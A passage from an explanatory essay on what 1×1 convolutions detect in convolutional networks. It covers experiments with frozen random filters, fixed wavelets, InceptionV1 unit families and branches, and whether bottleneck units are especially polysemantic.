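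Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the sweep with larger filters (5×5, 7×7 and 9×9). Freezing the filters reduced accuracy more as kernel size grew and less as expansion grew. With enough expansion, the loss vanished for 5×5 and 7×7 filters, but it remained for 9×9 filters even at *E* = 128. By the same count as before, *E* = 81 should be enough to produce every 9×9 kernel, so something other than the number of filters must cause the remaining loss.

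They attribute this to the shape of the filters. In trained 9×9 kernels, the weights vary most near the centre and much less near the edge, whereas random filters vary equally everywhere. To produce a kernel with small values at the edge, the 1×1 layer has to combine many random filters so that their outer values cancel. Such 1×1 weights exist, but they must be balanced quite precisely, and it is plausible that training doesn't reach them.

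Gavrikov and Keuper also found that the gap between the two versions shrinks in wider and deeper networks. Adding depth is an impractical way to close it, however, because the versions matched only at about 260 layers.

### Training one kind of mixing at a time

Cazenavette and colleagues, who don't cite Gavrikov and Keuper, reached a similar result with a different design. They converted every convolution in a ResNet into a depthwise step, with nine filters per input channel, and a 1×1 step. They then trained the whole network, only the 1×1 weights, or only the depthwise filters, leaving any untrained part at its random initial values. They used the same number of epochs, batch size and learning rate in all three cases.

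On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the networks that learned only channel mixing were slightly less accurate than the fully trained ones, while those that learned only spatial mixing were much less accurate.

Cazenavette and colleagues chose nine filters per channel so that the 1×1 step would have as many weights as an ordinary 3×3 convolution. Nine is also the number of filters needed to produce every 3×3 kernel on a channel. If no nonlinearity separates the two steps, the trained 1×1 weights are an ordinary 3×3 kernel written in a different basis, which makes the small loss of accuracy less surprising.

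The poor result for spatial mixing is harder to interpret, because the depthwise filters have far fewer weights. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 5,184 weights in its depthwise filters and 36,864 in its 1×1 filters. Cazenavette and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and reply that ordinary convolutions also have much larger channel dimensions than spatial dimensions. This is true, but the comparison is still unfair, because a network that can train only about an eighth of its weights would probably do worse whatever those weights did.

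The ConvMixer experiments come closer to a fair test. ConvMixer consists mainly of alternating depthwise and 1×1 convolutions, so it needed no conversion. The CIFAR version has 128 channels and one 8×8 filter per channel, so each block has 8,192 spatial weights and 16,384 channel weights. The spatial-only network was again far less accurate, and the twofold difference in trainable weights seems unlikely to explain that.

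The success of channel mixing is also more surprising in ConvMixer. Each channel has a single random filter. The 1×1 layer can scale that filter's output or add it to the outputs from other channels, but it can't give the channel a different kernel, so the change-of-coordinates argument doesn't apply. The layer that first turns the image into channels was random too. Even so, the channels-only ConvMixers were only slightly behind the fully trained ones on ImageNet at every depth tested.

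When Cazenavette and colleagues made their converted ResNets much wider, the channels-only networks caught up completely. They interpret this to mean that a wide network contains enough useful random filters for the 1×1 layers to pick out. Gavrikov and Keuper's results on width fit this interpretation, although wider networks also have many more 1×1 weights to train.

### Fixed filters that fail

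Cazenavette and colleagues tested whether any fixed filter would work by replacing the independent random filters with three alternatives and training the 1×1 layers as before. Every version had the same number of trainable weights, so that number can't explain the differences in their results.

| Fixed spatial filters | What they bring to a position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different random filters for each channel | Varied weighted sums of its neighbourhood | Slightly below full training |
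| The same nine random filters for every channel | The same nine sums from each channel | Much lower |
| Box filters | The average of its neighbourhood | Lower still |
| Identity filters | Only its own value | Catastrophic failure |

With the identity filter, the network is a stack of 1×1 layers followed by an average over positions, so the shuffling argument explains why it failed. It had as many trainable 1×1 weights as the network that came close to full accuracy, but training them helped little because no layer brought in neighbouring values.

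A box filter brings in neighbouring values, but its output stays the same when the image is rotated by 90 degrees around the current position, and so does everything the 1×1 layers compute from it. So away from the image borders, no unit in such a network can respond more strongly to a vertical edge than to the same edge rotated to horizontal. This holds for any number of layers, any 1×1 weights and any ReLUs between them. The network can still detect a bright dot, for instance by comparing a pixel that came through a skip connection with the average around it.

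The version with nine shared filters doesn't have this limitation, since its 1×1 weights can still produce every 3×3 kernel. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute its drop in accuracy to correlation between the filters, which may explain what went wrong in training but didn't limit which kernels the weights could produce.

Gavrikov and Keuper also reused random weights in some experiments. In their ResNet-20 with 128-fold expansion, taking the filters of all layers from one shared block of random numbers lowered accuracy only from 91.89% to 91.58%. Shrinking that block to a sixteenth of its size, so that the largest layers contained repeated filters, gave 91.92%. In a network without expansion, a fourfold reduction lowered accuracy by 0.17 points and a tenfold reduction by about one point, while much larger reductions lowered it significantly.

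Repeating filters did no harm as long as a layer still had many different ones. Nine filters for a whole layer may be too few to train with, but this is a guess because Gavrikov and Keuper's network differs too much from Cazenavette's to be sure.

### Putting scrambled pixels back in place

Channel mixing seems especially unsuited to moving things around in an image, because a stack of 1×1 layers alone can only recolour each pixel in place. Cazenavette and colleagues therefore scrambled the pixels of every image with the same random permutation and trained ConvMixers to restore the original.

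With random spatial filters between them, the trained 1×1 layers restored handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs nearly as well as a fully trained network did. The restored images looked almost the same, and their measured errors were close.

The networks did better with more layers, more channels and larger kernels. A larger kernel adds no trainable weights to a channels-only network, but it increases the receptive field. The random filters determine how far information can travel, and the 1×1 weights select which of that information to use. By the receptive-field formula, four layers of 3×3 filters can bring in a pixel from at most four positions away, and sixteen layers of 7×7 filters can bring one in from at most 48. A scrambled CIFAR-10 pixel may have to travel up to 31 positions in each direction.

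Unlike most detection tasks, this task also requires the network to represent where each position is in the image, because each position needs its pixel from a different direction but the network applies the same weights everywhere. The padding around the borders probably makes this possible, since it is the only thing that looks different from different positions. Cazenavette and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

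### Fixed wavelets

Random filters are useful in an experiment because they rule out any benefit from well-chosen ones. *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (Guth, Zarka and Mallat, 2022) instead uses wavelets, which are small wave-like filters that each respond to a particular orientation and scale. Each complex-valued wavelet is equivalent to a pair of real filters a quarter of a cycle apart.

Each layer of their network applies a trained 1×1 convolution, then the fixed wavelets, then the modulus, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared outputs in each pair. Without the square root, this last step would be the energy model of complex cells. Guth and colleagues call it a phase collapse because it discards the exact positions of a wave's peaks and keeps the wave's strength. The network has no biases, and only the 1×1 layers and a final linear classifier are trained.

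They compared this with a scattering transform, which uses wavelets and moduli but no trained 1×1 layers. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering transform, no trained 1×1 layers | 27.7% | 73.0% |
| With trained 1×1 layers | 11.7% | 35.9% |
| With trained 1×1 layers and skip connections | 7.7% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 8.8% | 30.2% |

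The trained 1×1 layers halved the error on ImageNet and more than halved it on CIFAR-10. Skip connections let later layers use the wavelet outputs from both before and after the modulus, so the network could keep information about exact position where needed. With these connections, the network matched ResNet-18 on ImageNet with only 12 layers, counting the classifier.

This is the best result of any fixed-filter network here for its number of layers, but the wavelets build in a lot of knowledge about images. A 1×1 unit that receives their outputs only has to choose and combine oriented filters, rather than construct an edge filter from noise. This makes it more like a 1×1 unit above a trained spatial layer.

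Accuracy also depended on the nonlinearity. Guth and colleagues kept the wavelets and the trainable 1×1 layers but replaced the modulus with functions that reduce the strength of a wavelet response while keeping its phase. Accuracy fell considerably. So what such a network detects depends on the fixed steps as well as the 1×1 weights, because the fixed steps make small shifts of a pattern irrelevant.

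Guth and colleagues also show that the sum of four rectified phases, as in the ReLU version of a complex cell, approximates the modulus, so an ordinary network can perform nearly the same operation.

### Reading a unit above random filters

The whole network's high accuracy doesn't make any single 1×1 unit easy to interpret. Frozen filters make the weights harder to interpret, because we can learn something from a large weight on a channel that detects vertical edges, but almost nothing from one on a channel that computes a random pattern.

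It is better to look at the combined kernel, which Gavrikov and Keuper computed for the first layer of their modified ResNet-20. Without expansion, that layer had only 16 random filters to combine, and the resulting kernels still looked almost random. With more filters, the kernels became more structured, and in the 9×9 network they resembled those from ordinary training. They remained more varied than trained kernels even at the largest expansion. In deeper layers, no single kernel describes how a unit responds to the image, because the signal has already passed through ReLUs.

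Gavrikov and Keuper trained a network with a penalty that pushes the 1×1 weights towards zero, then removed 70% of those weights. Accuracy fell only from 91.57% to 91.34%. A unit with fewer connections is easier to inspect, but the remaining ones still connect it to random patterns.

A frozen network and a fully trained one of similar accuracy may not contain the same detectors. Cazenavette and colleagues found that their channels-only ResNets withstood adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image designed to cause errors, noticeably better than fully trained ones. The difference disappeared when training included perturbed images, but without them the two kinds of network evidently relied on different features.

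Freezing the spatial filters also forces the 1×1 layers to do work they may not do otherwise. In ordinary training, both kinds of layer learn together, and the spatial filters can become good edge detectors by themselves. A 1×1 unit above them might combine their outputs into something new or merely pass them on. Finding out which requires examining the units of a normally trained network.

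## What 1×1 units respond to in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a good network to examine because researchers have studied its units unusually closely. Olah and colleagues, who read the weights of its curve detectors in *Zoom In*, also sorted all 1,056 units in its first five layers into families. They judged the units mainly by images optimised to activate them, photographs that activate them, and their weights to the layers before and after.

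The second of these layers, conv2d1, is a 1×1 convolution with 64 input channels and 64 units. It only recombines its input channels and does not reduce their number, although Szegedy and colleagues list it as the reduction layer before a 3×3 convolution.

### Complex Gabor units

The first layer, conv2d0, applies 7×7 filters to the pixels. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) counts 28 Gabor filters among the layer's 64 units. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its borders, and it responds to edges or stripes of one orientation at one position. The Gabor filters in conv2d0 almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so one responds to an edge and the other to the same edge with dark and light swapped.

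Some units in conv2d1 respond to edges of one orientation but depend little on which side is dark or exactly where the edge lies. Olah and colleagues call them complex Gabor units because they resemble the complex cells of the visual cortex. Several first-layer Gabor filters of similar orientation excite each unit, including pairs with dark and light swapped. The units therefore do more than copy their inputs. They have the same construction as the rectified Sobel pair, except that training produced it.

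The weights are good evidence for this interpretation. The layer has only 4,096 of them, and the filters in the layer below act directly on pixels, so we can view those filters as small colour pictures. A 1×1 unit's input channels are rarely this easy to interpret.

However, the 1×1 weights may not account for all of the tolerance to position, because the 3×3 max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1 already covers shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. Even a conv2d1 unit that copied a single Gabor channel would tolerate small shifts.

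Pooling is less likely to explain the tolerance to reversed contrast, at least for a single edge. For fine stripes, tolerance to reversed contrast is harder to separate from tolerance to shifts, because reversing the contrast of regular stripes is the same as shifting them by half a period.

The next layer, a 3×3 convolution, combines the orientations that conv2d1 provides into spatial arrangements. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) traces two of its units back to line-like complex Gabor units. One detects small circles, and its weights favour edges that run around a centre. The other detects diverging lines, and its weights favour edges that point away from a centre.

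Negative weights matter in conv2d1 too. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that perpendicular lines in conv2d0 inhibit the edge detectors in conv2d1. The worked example rejected edges of the wrong orientation in the same way, by subtracting the Gy channels.

Cammarata and colleagues also found that tiny changes in a drawn curve can greatly change a curve detector's output. They saw the same fragility in the Gabor family of conv2d1, so units that tolerate some change in position may not be robust in general.

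### The other families in conv2d1

Dey and colleagues list the catalogue's other groups in this layer as ordinary Gabor, low frequency, colour contrast, colour, multicolour, hatch and uncategorised units. Colour-contrast units respond to one hue on one side and a roughly opposite hue on the other. Like the complex Gabor units, some of them tolerate more variation than their first-layer counterparts.

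Hatch units respond to crossed textures, which look the same after a quarter turn. A 1×1 unit could produce this response by adding perpendicular Gabor channels, although a plain sum would also respond to one set of stripes alone. A suitable negative bias would help suppress the response to single stripes, but only over a limited range of contrasts.

Most of these families therefore respond to spatial patterns in the image. The first layer compares pixels, and conv2d1 combines the results, treating some as equivalent.

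The labels are rough. Olah and colleagues describe the families as ad hoc and say they gave many units only a few minutes of attention. They couldn't categorise unit 44, for example. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, a method for separating overlapping features, and found that this unit contributes to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. So at least one unit in this early 1×1 layer appears to be polysemantic.

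### Tuning dimensions in the first two layers

Dey and colleagues studied the same two layers by looking for tuning dimensions instead of starting from individual units. A tuning dimension is a property of an image, such as the angle of an edge, that accounts for much of the variation in a group of units.

The researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the values of all channels in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They then summarised these values with 16 directions in channel space, using either principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, or independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be perpendicular.

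For each direction, they chose 32 evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest observed values and optimised an image to reproduce each point. A person then looked at the images in order and named the property that changed.

Dey and colleagues first tried this on an artificial set of 28 Gabor filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Phase here determines which side of an edge is dark. Independent component analysis recovered all three properties, while principal component analysis missed the angle.

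In InceptionV1, each of the two layers, conv2d0 and conv2d1, was expected to have seven dimensions: the same three Gabor properties and four colour contrasts. Independent component analysis found all seven in both layers. Principal component analysis missed frequency and green–red contrast in conv2d0, but only green–red contrast in conv2d1.

This is decent evidence that spatial properties still account for much of the variation after the 1×1 layer, but not that the layer detects anything new, because a layer that copied conv2d0 would probably give the same result. Phase also appeared in conv2d1, probably because of the layer's ordinary Gabor units, since complex Gabor units should largely ignore it.

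The study isn't fully independent of the catalogue either, because Dey and colleagues took their seven expectations from it. They acknowledge that naming the dimensions is subjective and that people notice a change more easily when they expect it.

Dey and colleagues made their images with Lucent, a software library that includes a version of InceptionV1. Gorton later found that this version differed from the original in a normalization step, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. If Dey and colleagues used it, they studied a slightly different network from the one in the catalogue.

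### One third of the early units

After the 3×3 layer, the network consists of modules with four parallel branches. One is a 1×1 convolution, another ends in a 3×3 convolution, a third ends in a 5×5 convolution, and the fourth applies 3×3 max pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution. The catalogue ends with the first two modules, mixed3a and mixed3b.

The table gives the number of units from each branch, based on the layer sizes in Szegedy and colleagues' paper. The unit numbers in brackets start from zero and assume that the branches are in the order shown.

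| Module | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Max pooling, then 1×1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 64 (0–63) | 128 (64–191) | 32 (192–223) | 32 (224–255) |
| mixed3b | 128 (0–127) | 192 (128–319) | 96 (320–415) | 64 (416–479) |
| mixed4a | 192 (0–191) | 208 (192–399) | 48 (400–447) | 64 (448–511) |

1×1 convolutions produce all 64 units in conv2d1, 96 in mixed3a and 192 in mixed3b, for a total of 352 of the 1,056 early units, or one third. Across all nine modules, they produce 2,416 of 5,488 units, or 44%. These counts exclude the reducing layers inside the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, whose outputs never leave the module.

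Of the 352 units, 96 belong to the pooling branches. The other 256 include conv2d1 and the 1×1 branch of mixed3a, which both directly follow a max-pooling step in the network's main path. Only the 128 units in the 1×1 branch of mixed3b take the previous layer's outputs with no pooling in between.

### Curves, colours and frequency edges by branch

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that related units are often in the same branch. All 30 curve-related units in mixed3b are in that layer's 5×5 branch, and all nine units in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour are in mixed3a's 5×5 branch. If units were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be below 1 in 10²⁰ for the curve units and 1 in 10⁸ for the colour units.

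The published unit numbers fit the assumed channel order. Unit 379 of mixed3b, the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely, falls in the 5×5 range. Unit 406 of mixed4a, which detects the tilted tops of cups and pans, also falls in its module's 5×5 range, and they discuss it when describing that module's 5×5 branch.

| Family | Layer | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Gabor units | conv2d1 | The whole layer is 1×1 |
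| High-low frequency detectors | mixed3a | 3×3 for units 70, 110, 112 and 136 |
| Black and white against colour | mixed3a | 5×5 for all nine |
| Curve-related units | mixed3b | 5×5 for all 30 |
| Object boundary detectors | mixed3b | 5×5 for units 345, 368 and 376; 3×3 for unit 151 |
| Larger high-low frequency detectors | mixed4a | 1×1 for unit 93; 3×3 for units 245, 301 and 392 |

High-low frequency detectors respond where fine texture on one side meets coarser or smoother texture on the other, as with a sharp object in front of a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues identified fifteen of them in mixed3a (*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, 2021). High-frequency channels excite each detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, and low-frequency channels do the opposite. These input channels mostly respond similarly at any orientation, so the detector's direction comes from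 the layout of its weights.

A 1×1 unit has weights at only one spatial position, so it can't weight two sides of its input differently, and neither can a unit that follows max pooling. Schubert and colleagues found two-sided weights in all fifteen detectors, so all of them must come from the 3×3 or 5×5 branch, including those without a published unit number.

The layer below mixed3b already contains curve detectors, so a 1×1 unit in mixed3b could detect curves by copying or combining them, but none learned to do so during training.

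Kernel size might explain this, since a wider window helps to join pieces of a curve. Voss and colleagues doubt that it explains everything. Mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent modules with fairly similar features, but the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curves and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has no colour units.

They suggest that the two layers within a branch reinforce each other during training. The first layer learns features useful to the second, and the second learns features that build on what the first supplies. If this is right, a plain 1×1 branch should be less likely to specialise, because it has only one layer and takes its inputs directly from all the channels below.

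### What the 1×1 branches hold

It is easier to tell which families the 1×1 branches lack than which they contain. They lack the curve-related units of mixed3b and the black-and-white units of mixed3a. At least some of the black-and-white units don't need a wide window, so a 1×1 unit could compute the same thing just as well. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a black-and-white detector in mixed3a whose large weights are almost all negative and come from colour channels, so it responds when no colour is present.

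Unit 93 of mixed4a is the clearest candidate for a spatial detector in a 1×1 branch. Olah and colleagues list it with three other high-low frequency detectors that work at a larger scale, but they don't analyse it. If both the label and the channel order are right, this unit responds to an arrangement of textures that its weights can't create, so the arrangement must already be present in the channels it receives from mixed3b.

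Sorting whole units into branches can also be misleading, because a feature may be spread over several units. When Gorton analysed all the branches of mixed3b together, many features seemed to be spread across branches. Gorton had initially expected each feature to be in the branch with the smallest kernel that could capture it. Curve features were among the most concentrated, and the most specialised feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. A 1×1 unit that looks meaningless alone may therefore carry part of a feature whose other parts are in a spatial branch.

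Some 1×1 branches in later modules may specialise in colour. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found that the units in mixed4d's 1×1 branch (112 of the module's 528) generally carry a large part of the colour features. Features for animal parts depended more on the 5×5 branch.

This division would make sense, since refining colour detection often requires no new comparison between positions. But Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full classification, and the 5×5 branch of mixed3a also contains colour units, so training doesn't always produce this division.

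### Units that follow max pooling

The 96 units in the early pooling branches have 1×1 weights, but the pooling before them combines neighbouring positions. Each unit adds up one maximum per channel, and these maxima can come from different positions in the 3×3 window.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on a channel for vertical edges and 1 on a channel for red. If the edge channel reaches 5 at the left of the window and the red channel reaches 4 at the right, the weighted sum is 9. It would also be 9 if the two swapped sides. The unit can respond to an edge and something red close together, but its output doesn't depend on which is on the left.

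A channel that is active anywhere in the window raises the unit's output if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The unit therefore responds most when the channels with negative weights are silent throughout the window.

A plain 1×1 unit can do neither, so we should count the units that follow pooling separately when asking what 1×1 convolutions detect. Their selectivity among channels comes from the 1×1 weights, but their tolerance to position comes at least partly from the pooling.

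### Tests behind the labels

Researchers have tested the curve detectors much more thoroughly than any 1×1 unit discussed here. For unit 379, one researcher labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels separated cleanly by activation strength. Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves of varying orientation and curvature, the best of which raised the detectors' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average. The work took months, rather than the week the team had expected.

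Schubert and colleagues tested the high-low frequency detectors with artificial patterns, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered all 360 degrees.

Both families come from spatial convolutions. The case for the complex Gabor units depends on weights, optimised images and photographs. Optimised images provide some causal evidence, but they don't show how the units respond to ordinary edges or how removing them would affect the network.

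A simple, direct test would be to slide a striped pattern of the preferred orientation through a full cycle and record the unit's output. The steadier the output, the closer the unit comes to a complex cell. Repeating the test on the max-pooled first-layer channels would show how much of the tolerance to shifts was already present in those channels. Switching the units off and measuring the effect on later detectors would test what they contribute to the network.

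It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other networks. InceptionV1 predates batch normalization, and its first-layer filters are messier than those of a later version trained with batch normalization. Few networks have a 1×1 convolution as their second layer, so complex Gabor units in other networks may have to form in a spatial convolution.

Schubert and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always about 30% of the way through the network. In the ResNet, they are in the 3×3 convolution of a bottleneck.

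## Units inside bottlenecks

Every 3×3 and 5×5 unit in an InceptionV1 module takes all of its input from a reducing layer. ResNet-50 also has an expanding layer after the spatial convolution.

### What a bottleneck saves and loses

The module mixed3a receives 192 channels, and its 5×5 branch has 32 output units. A 5×5 convolution that took all 192 channels directly would need about ten times as many weights as the branch uses with its bottleneck.

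| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 reducing layer, 192 to 16 channels | 192 × 16 | 3,072 |
| 5×5 convolution, 16 to 32 channels | 25 × 16 × 32 | 12,800 |
| Both layers together | | 15,872 |
| 5×5 convolution without a reducing layer | 25 × 192 × 32 | 153,600 |

The direct convolution would multiply by each weight once at each of 28 × 28 positions, for a total of about 120 million multiplications per image. That is nearly as many as the 128 million operations Szegedy and colleagues list for the whole module.

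The saving comes at a price. Let *R* be the 16×192 matrix of reducing weights, and let *K(d)* be the 32×16 matrix of 5×5 weights at offset *d*. If we ignore the ReLU between the layers, the map from the 192 channels at that offset to the 32 outputs is

$$E(d)=K(d)\,R$$

The rank of this matrix is at most 16, because everything passes through 16 numbers. A direct convolution could reach a rank of 32.

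The limit is tighter than this comparison suggests, because *R* is the same at all 25 offsets. A direct convolution could use different combinations of channels at each offset, and together these could cover all 192 dimensions of channel space. With the bottleneck, every offset uses the same 16 dimensions, and the other 176 have no effect on any of the 32 units. This part of the loss is exact even with the ReLU, because two inputs that give the same 16 weighted sums at every position also give the same outputs at every later step in the branch.

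Each of the 32 units has its own 25 × 16 = 400 weights, so the units can still detect 32 different spatial arrangements of the same 16 quantities.

Designers had reasons to expect only a small loss of information. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) argues that the outputs of nearby units are highly correlated, so a network can reduce the number of channels before a spatial convolution and keep a similarly expressive representation. The module's other branches also receive all 192 channels and may keep information that the 5×5 branch drops.

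"Bottleneck" covers a wide range of compression, even within GoogLeNet.

| Module | Input channels | Kept for the 3×3 branch | Kept for the 5×5 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 192 | 96 | 16 |
| mixed3b | 256 | 128 | 32 |
| mixed4a | 480 | 96 | 16 |
| mixed5b | 832 | 192 | 48 |

The bottleneck in the 3×3 branch of mixed3a halves the number of channels, while the one in the 5×5 branch of mixed4a reduces it by a factor of thirty, so any general claim about bottleneck units has to cover both degrees of compression.

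In an early ResNet-50 block, the reducing layer has 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights, the 3×3 convolution has 36,864, and the expanding layer has 16,384. The total is 69,632, compared with 589,824 for a single 3×3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" compares the block with the one in ResNet-34, which has two 3×3 convolutions on 64 channels and 73,728 weights. The bottleneck handles four times as many channels with slightly fewer weights.

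If we ignore the nonlinearities, the 256-to-256 map at each of the nine offsets has a rank of at most 64. The expanding layer's 256 outputs also lie in a 64-dimensional subspace, a limit that the 5×5 branch in GoogLeNet doesn't have. But the skip connection adds the original 256 channels to these outputs, so information that the reducing layer drops can still reach later layers.

### What a reducing layer selects

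The reducing layer determines which image patterns the spatial filter can compare. Suppose one channel responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the left, and another to those that are brighter on the right. A dark bar on a light background has one edge of each kind. A pattern whose brightness rises in two steps from left to right has two edges of the second kind. Suppose also that the two edges in each pattern are two positions apart and that every edge produces a response of 3.

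A reducing unit with weights of 1 and 1 gives 3 at both edges of the bar and both edges of the staircase. A 5×5 filter that takes only this unit's output can't tell the two pictures apart, even though both edges fit inside its window. If a second reducing unit copies the first channel, it gives 3 and 0 for the bar and 0 and 0 for the staircase, so the spatial filter can distinguish them.

Discarding polarity might also be useful. With the single reducing unit, one spatial filter detects pairs of edges regardless of which side of each edge is bright, a task that would otherwise take several filters.

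The weights of a trained spatial unit indicate what kind of quantities it uses from the layer below. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) took a unit that detects cars, treated the weights at each position of its kernel as a separate list with one weight per channel, and optimised an image for each list. The images for the upper part of the kernel showed windows, and those for the lower part showed wheels. Each list has the same form as the weights of a 1×1 unit. A reducing layer placed before such a unit has to output some combination of channels that distinguishes windows from wheels.

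Some detectors need only a few combinations of input channels. *Visualizing Weights* also analyses six high-low frequency detectors with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of weights by a few non-negative components. Two components, one for high and one for low frequencies, explain much of how these detectors depend on conv2d2, the 3×3 layer before mixed3a. The detectors differ mainly in how they arrange the two components in space. In principle, two reducing units could supply all six detectors, so a rank limit of 96 or even 16 would have little effect on them.

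All of this is consistent with the view that 1×1 layers only mix channels, and I think that view is mostly right for reducing layers. The reducing unit treats every position alike, and the 5×5 filter does all the comparing between positions. But the word "only" is misleading, because a spatial filter can't recover a distinction that the mixing has removed. For example, we need the 1×1 layer's weights to explain why the filter confuses the bar with the staircase.

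### What an expanding layer adds

Like the 1×1 unit above the rectified Sobel filters, an expanding unit receives channels that have just passed through a spatial convolution and a ReLU. It can therefore respond to a pattern that no single input channel detects.

This is a more serious problem for the phrase "only channel mixing". If the expanding unit picks out the pattern and none of the 3×3 units does, the selectivity comes from the 1×1 weights, even though every comparison between neighbouring values happens in the 3×3 layer. Channel mixing is then how the expanding unit detects the pattern.

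It is less clear how often trained expanding units do this. Gavrikov and Keuper found that bottleneck ResNets lose only about three to five points on ImageNet when their spatial filters stay random, which suggests that learned 1×1 weights can account for much of the accuracy. But they trained the reducing and expanding layers together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

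The skip connection also gives the defender a better argument. He et al. apply the block's last ReLU only after adding the block's input to the expanding layer's output. An expanding unit can therefore raise or lower a channel that already has a meaning, without having to define a new one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, which used no bottlenecks, layers generally had smaller responses in residual networks than in equivalent networks without skip connections, and the responses were smaller still in deeper residual networks. If bottleneck networks behave the same way, many expanding units make small corrections.

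The two roles also overlap. GoogLeNet has no expanding layers, but the reducing layers of mixed3b take all 256 outputs of mixed3a, including rectified 3×3 and 5×5 channels. A reducing unit there can combine finished detectors into a new one, as an expanding unit can, while it selects what the next spatial filter will compare. Reducing units at the start of a ResNet block can do the same.

### Are reducing units especially polysemantic?

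*Visualizing Weights* recommends skipping bottleneck layers when tracing how a unit works. It says that connecting the unit to the wider layer before the bottleneck is often more helpful, because bottleneck layers compress so much information that they are "often polysemantic". The article doesn't count polysemantic units or compare bottleneck layers with other layers.

The reasoning fits theoretical work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a feature's capacity as, roughly, the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself, and explains that the capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. If the 5×5 branch of mixed3a had to represent 40 features in its 16 channels, their average capacity would be at most 0.4, and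 some features would have to overlap.

When Szegedy and colleagues designed GoogLeNet, they wanted to compress signals only where a computationally heavy convolution had to combine many of them, because "compressed information is harder to model". They meant harder for the rest of the network, but compressed information may well be harder for people to understand too.

However, compression doesn't have to produce polysemantic units. A reducing layer can drop features that its spatial filter doesn't need, or merge features that belong together. For example, a unit that adds up fine textures of every orientation compresses several channels into one but still has a single, describable meaning. The argument for polysemantic units works only if the spatial filter needs more distinct features than the reducing layer has channels, and nobody knows how many features the filter needs in a real branch.

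Polysemantic channels may also result from the choice of basis. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that channels can be polysemantic because a network has too few of them, or because nothing in particular favors aligning features with individual channels. The ReLUs in GoogLeNet's reducing layers make the second problem less severe because they somewhat favor this alignment during training.

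Conv2d1 also comes directly before a spatial convolution, but it doesn't compress its input, and many of its units have clear descriptions. So coming before a spatial convolution doesn't by itself make units hard to interpret. Conv2d1 is also a very early layer, which probably makes its units easier to describe.

No direct comparison of reducing units with other units in the same network has turned up, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The nearby evidence is mixed:

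- Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored channels in the last two stages of a ResNet-50. Channels in the last stage had higher polysemanticity scores, although every kind of layer there is twice as wide as in the stage before.
- Hesse and colleagues examined the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels. Channel 1660 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, so even a very wide layer has polysemantic units.
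- *PURE* (2024) sorted the images that most activate each unit into two clusters and measured how much more alike the images in each cluster were. The improvement seemed smaller in the 512-unit penultimate layer of a ResNet-34 than in the 2,048-unit layer of a ResNet-101, which may mean that the narrower layer is less polysemantic.

These comparisons don't refute the claim about bottlenecks, because they are between stages or between whole networks, and depth is an obvious confounder. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the share of polysemantic units in InceptionV1 grows with depth, and that clean and polysemantic units often occur in the same layer. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) provides some evidence for the claim, reporting that wider convolutional and linear layers tend to be more interpretable.

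Gupta and Kumar's score also has a weakness. They took the 50 image patches that most activate a channel, represented each as a vector, and grouped them into two to five clusters. The score multiplies three quantities: how separate the clusters are, how well they match the image classes, and how distinctly text labels describe them. To estimate how separate clusters would be by chance, they randomly rotated all the vectors together. But rotation doesn't change the distances between vectors, so the clusters stay the same, and the baseline as described can't distinguish real clusters from chance ones.

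InceptionV1 would allow a much cleaner test. In mixed3b, three groups of units take the same 256 input channels: the 32 reducing units of the 5×5 branch, the 128 reducing units of the 3×3 branch and the 128 units of the plain 1×1 branch. All three groups have the same kernel size, nonlinearity and depth. If compression causes polysemanticity, the group of 32 should be the most polysemantic. A difference between the two groups of 128 would suggest that the units' role has an effect, since both groups have the same width.

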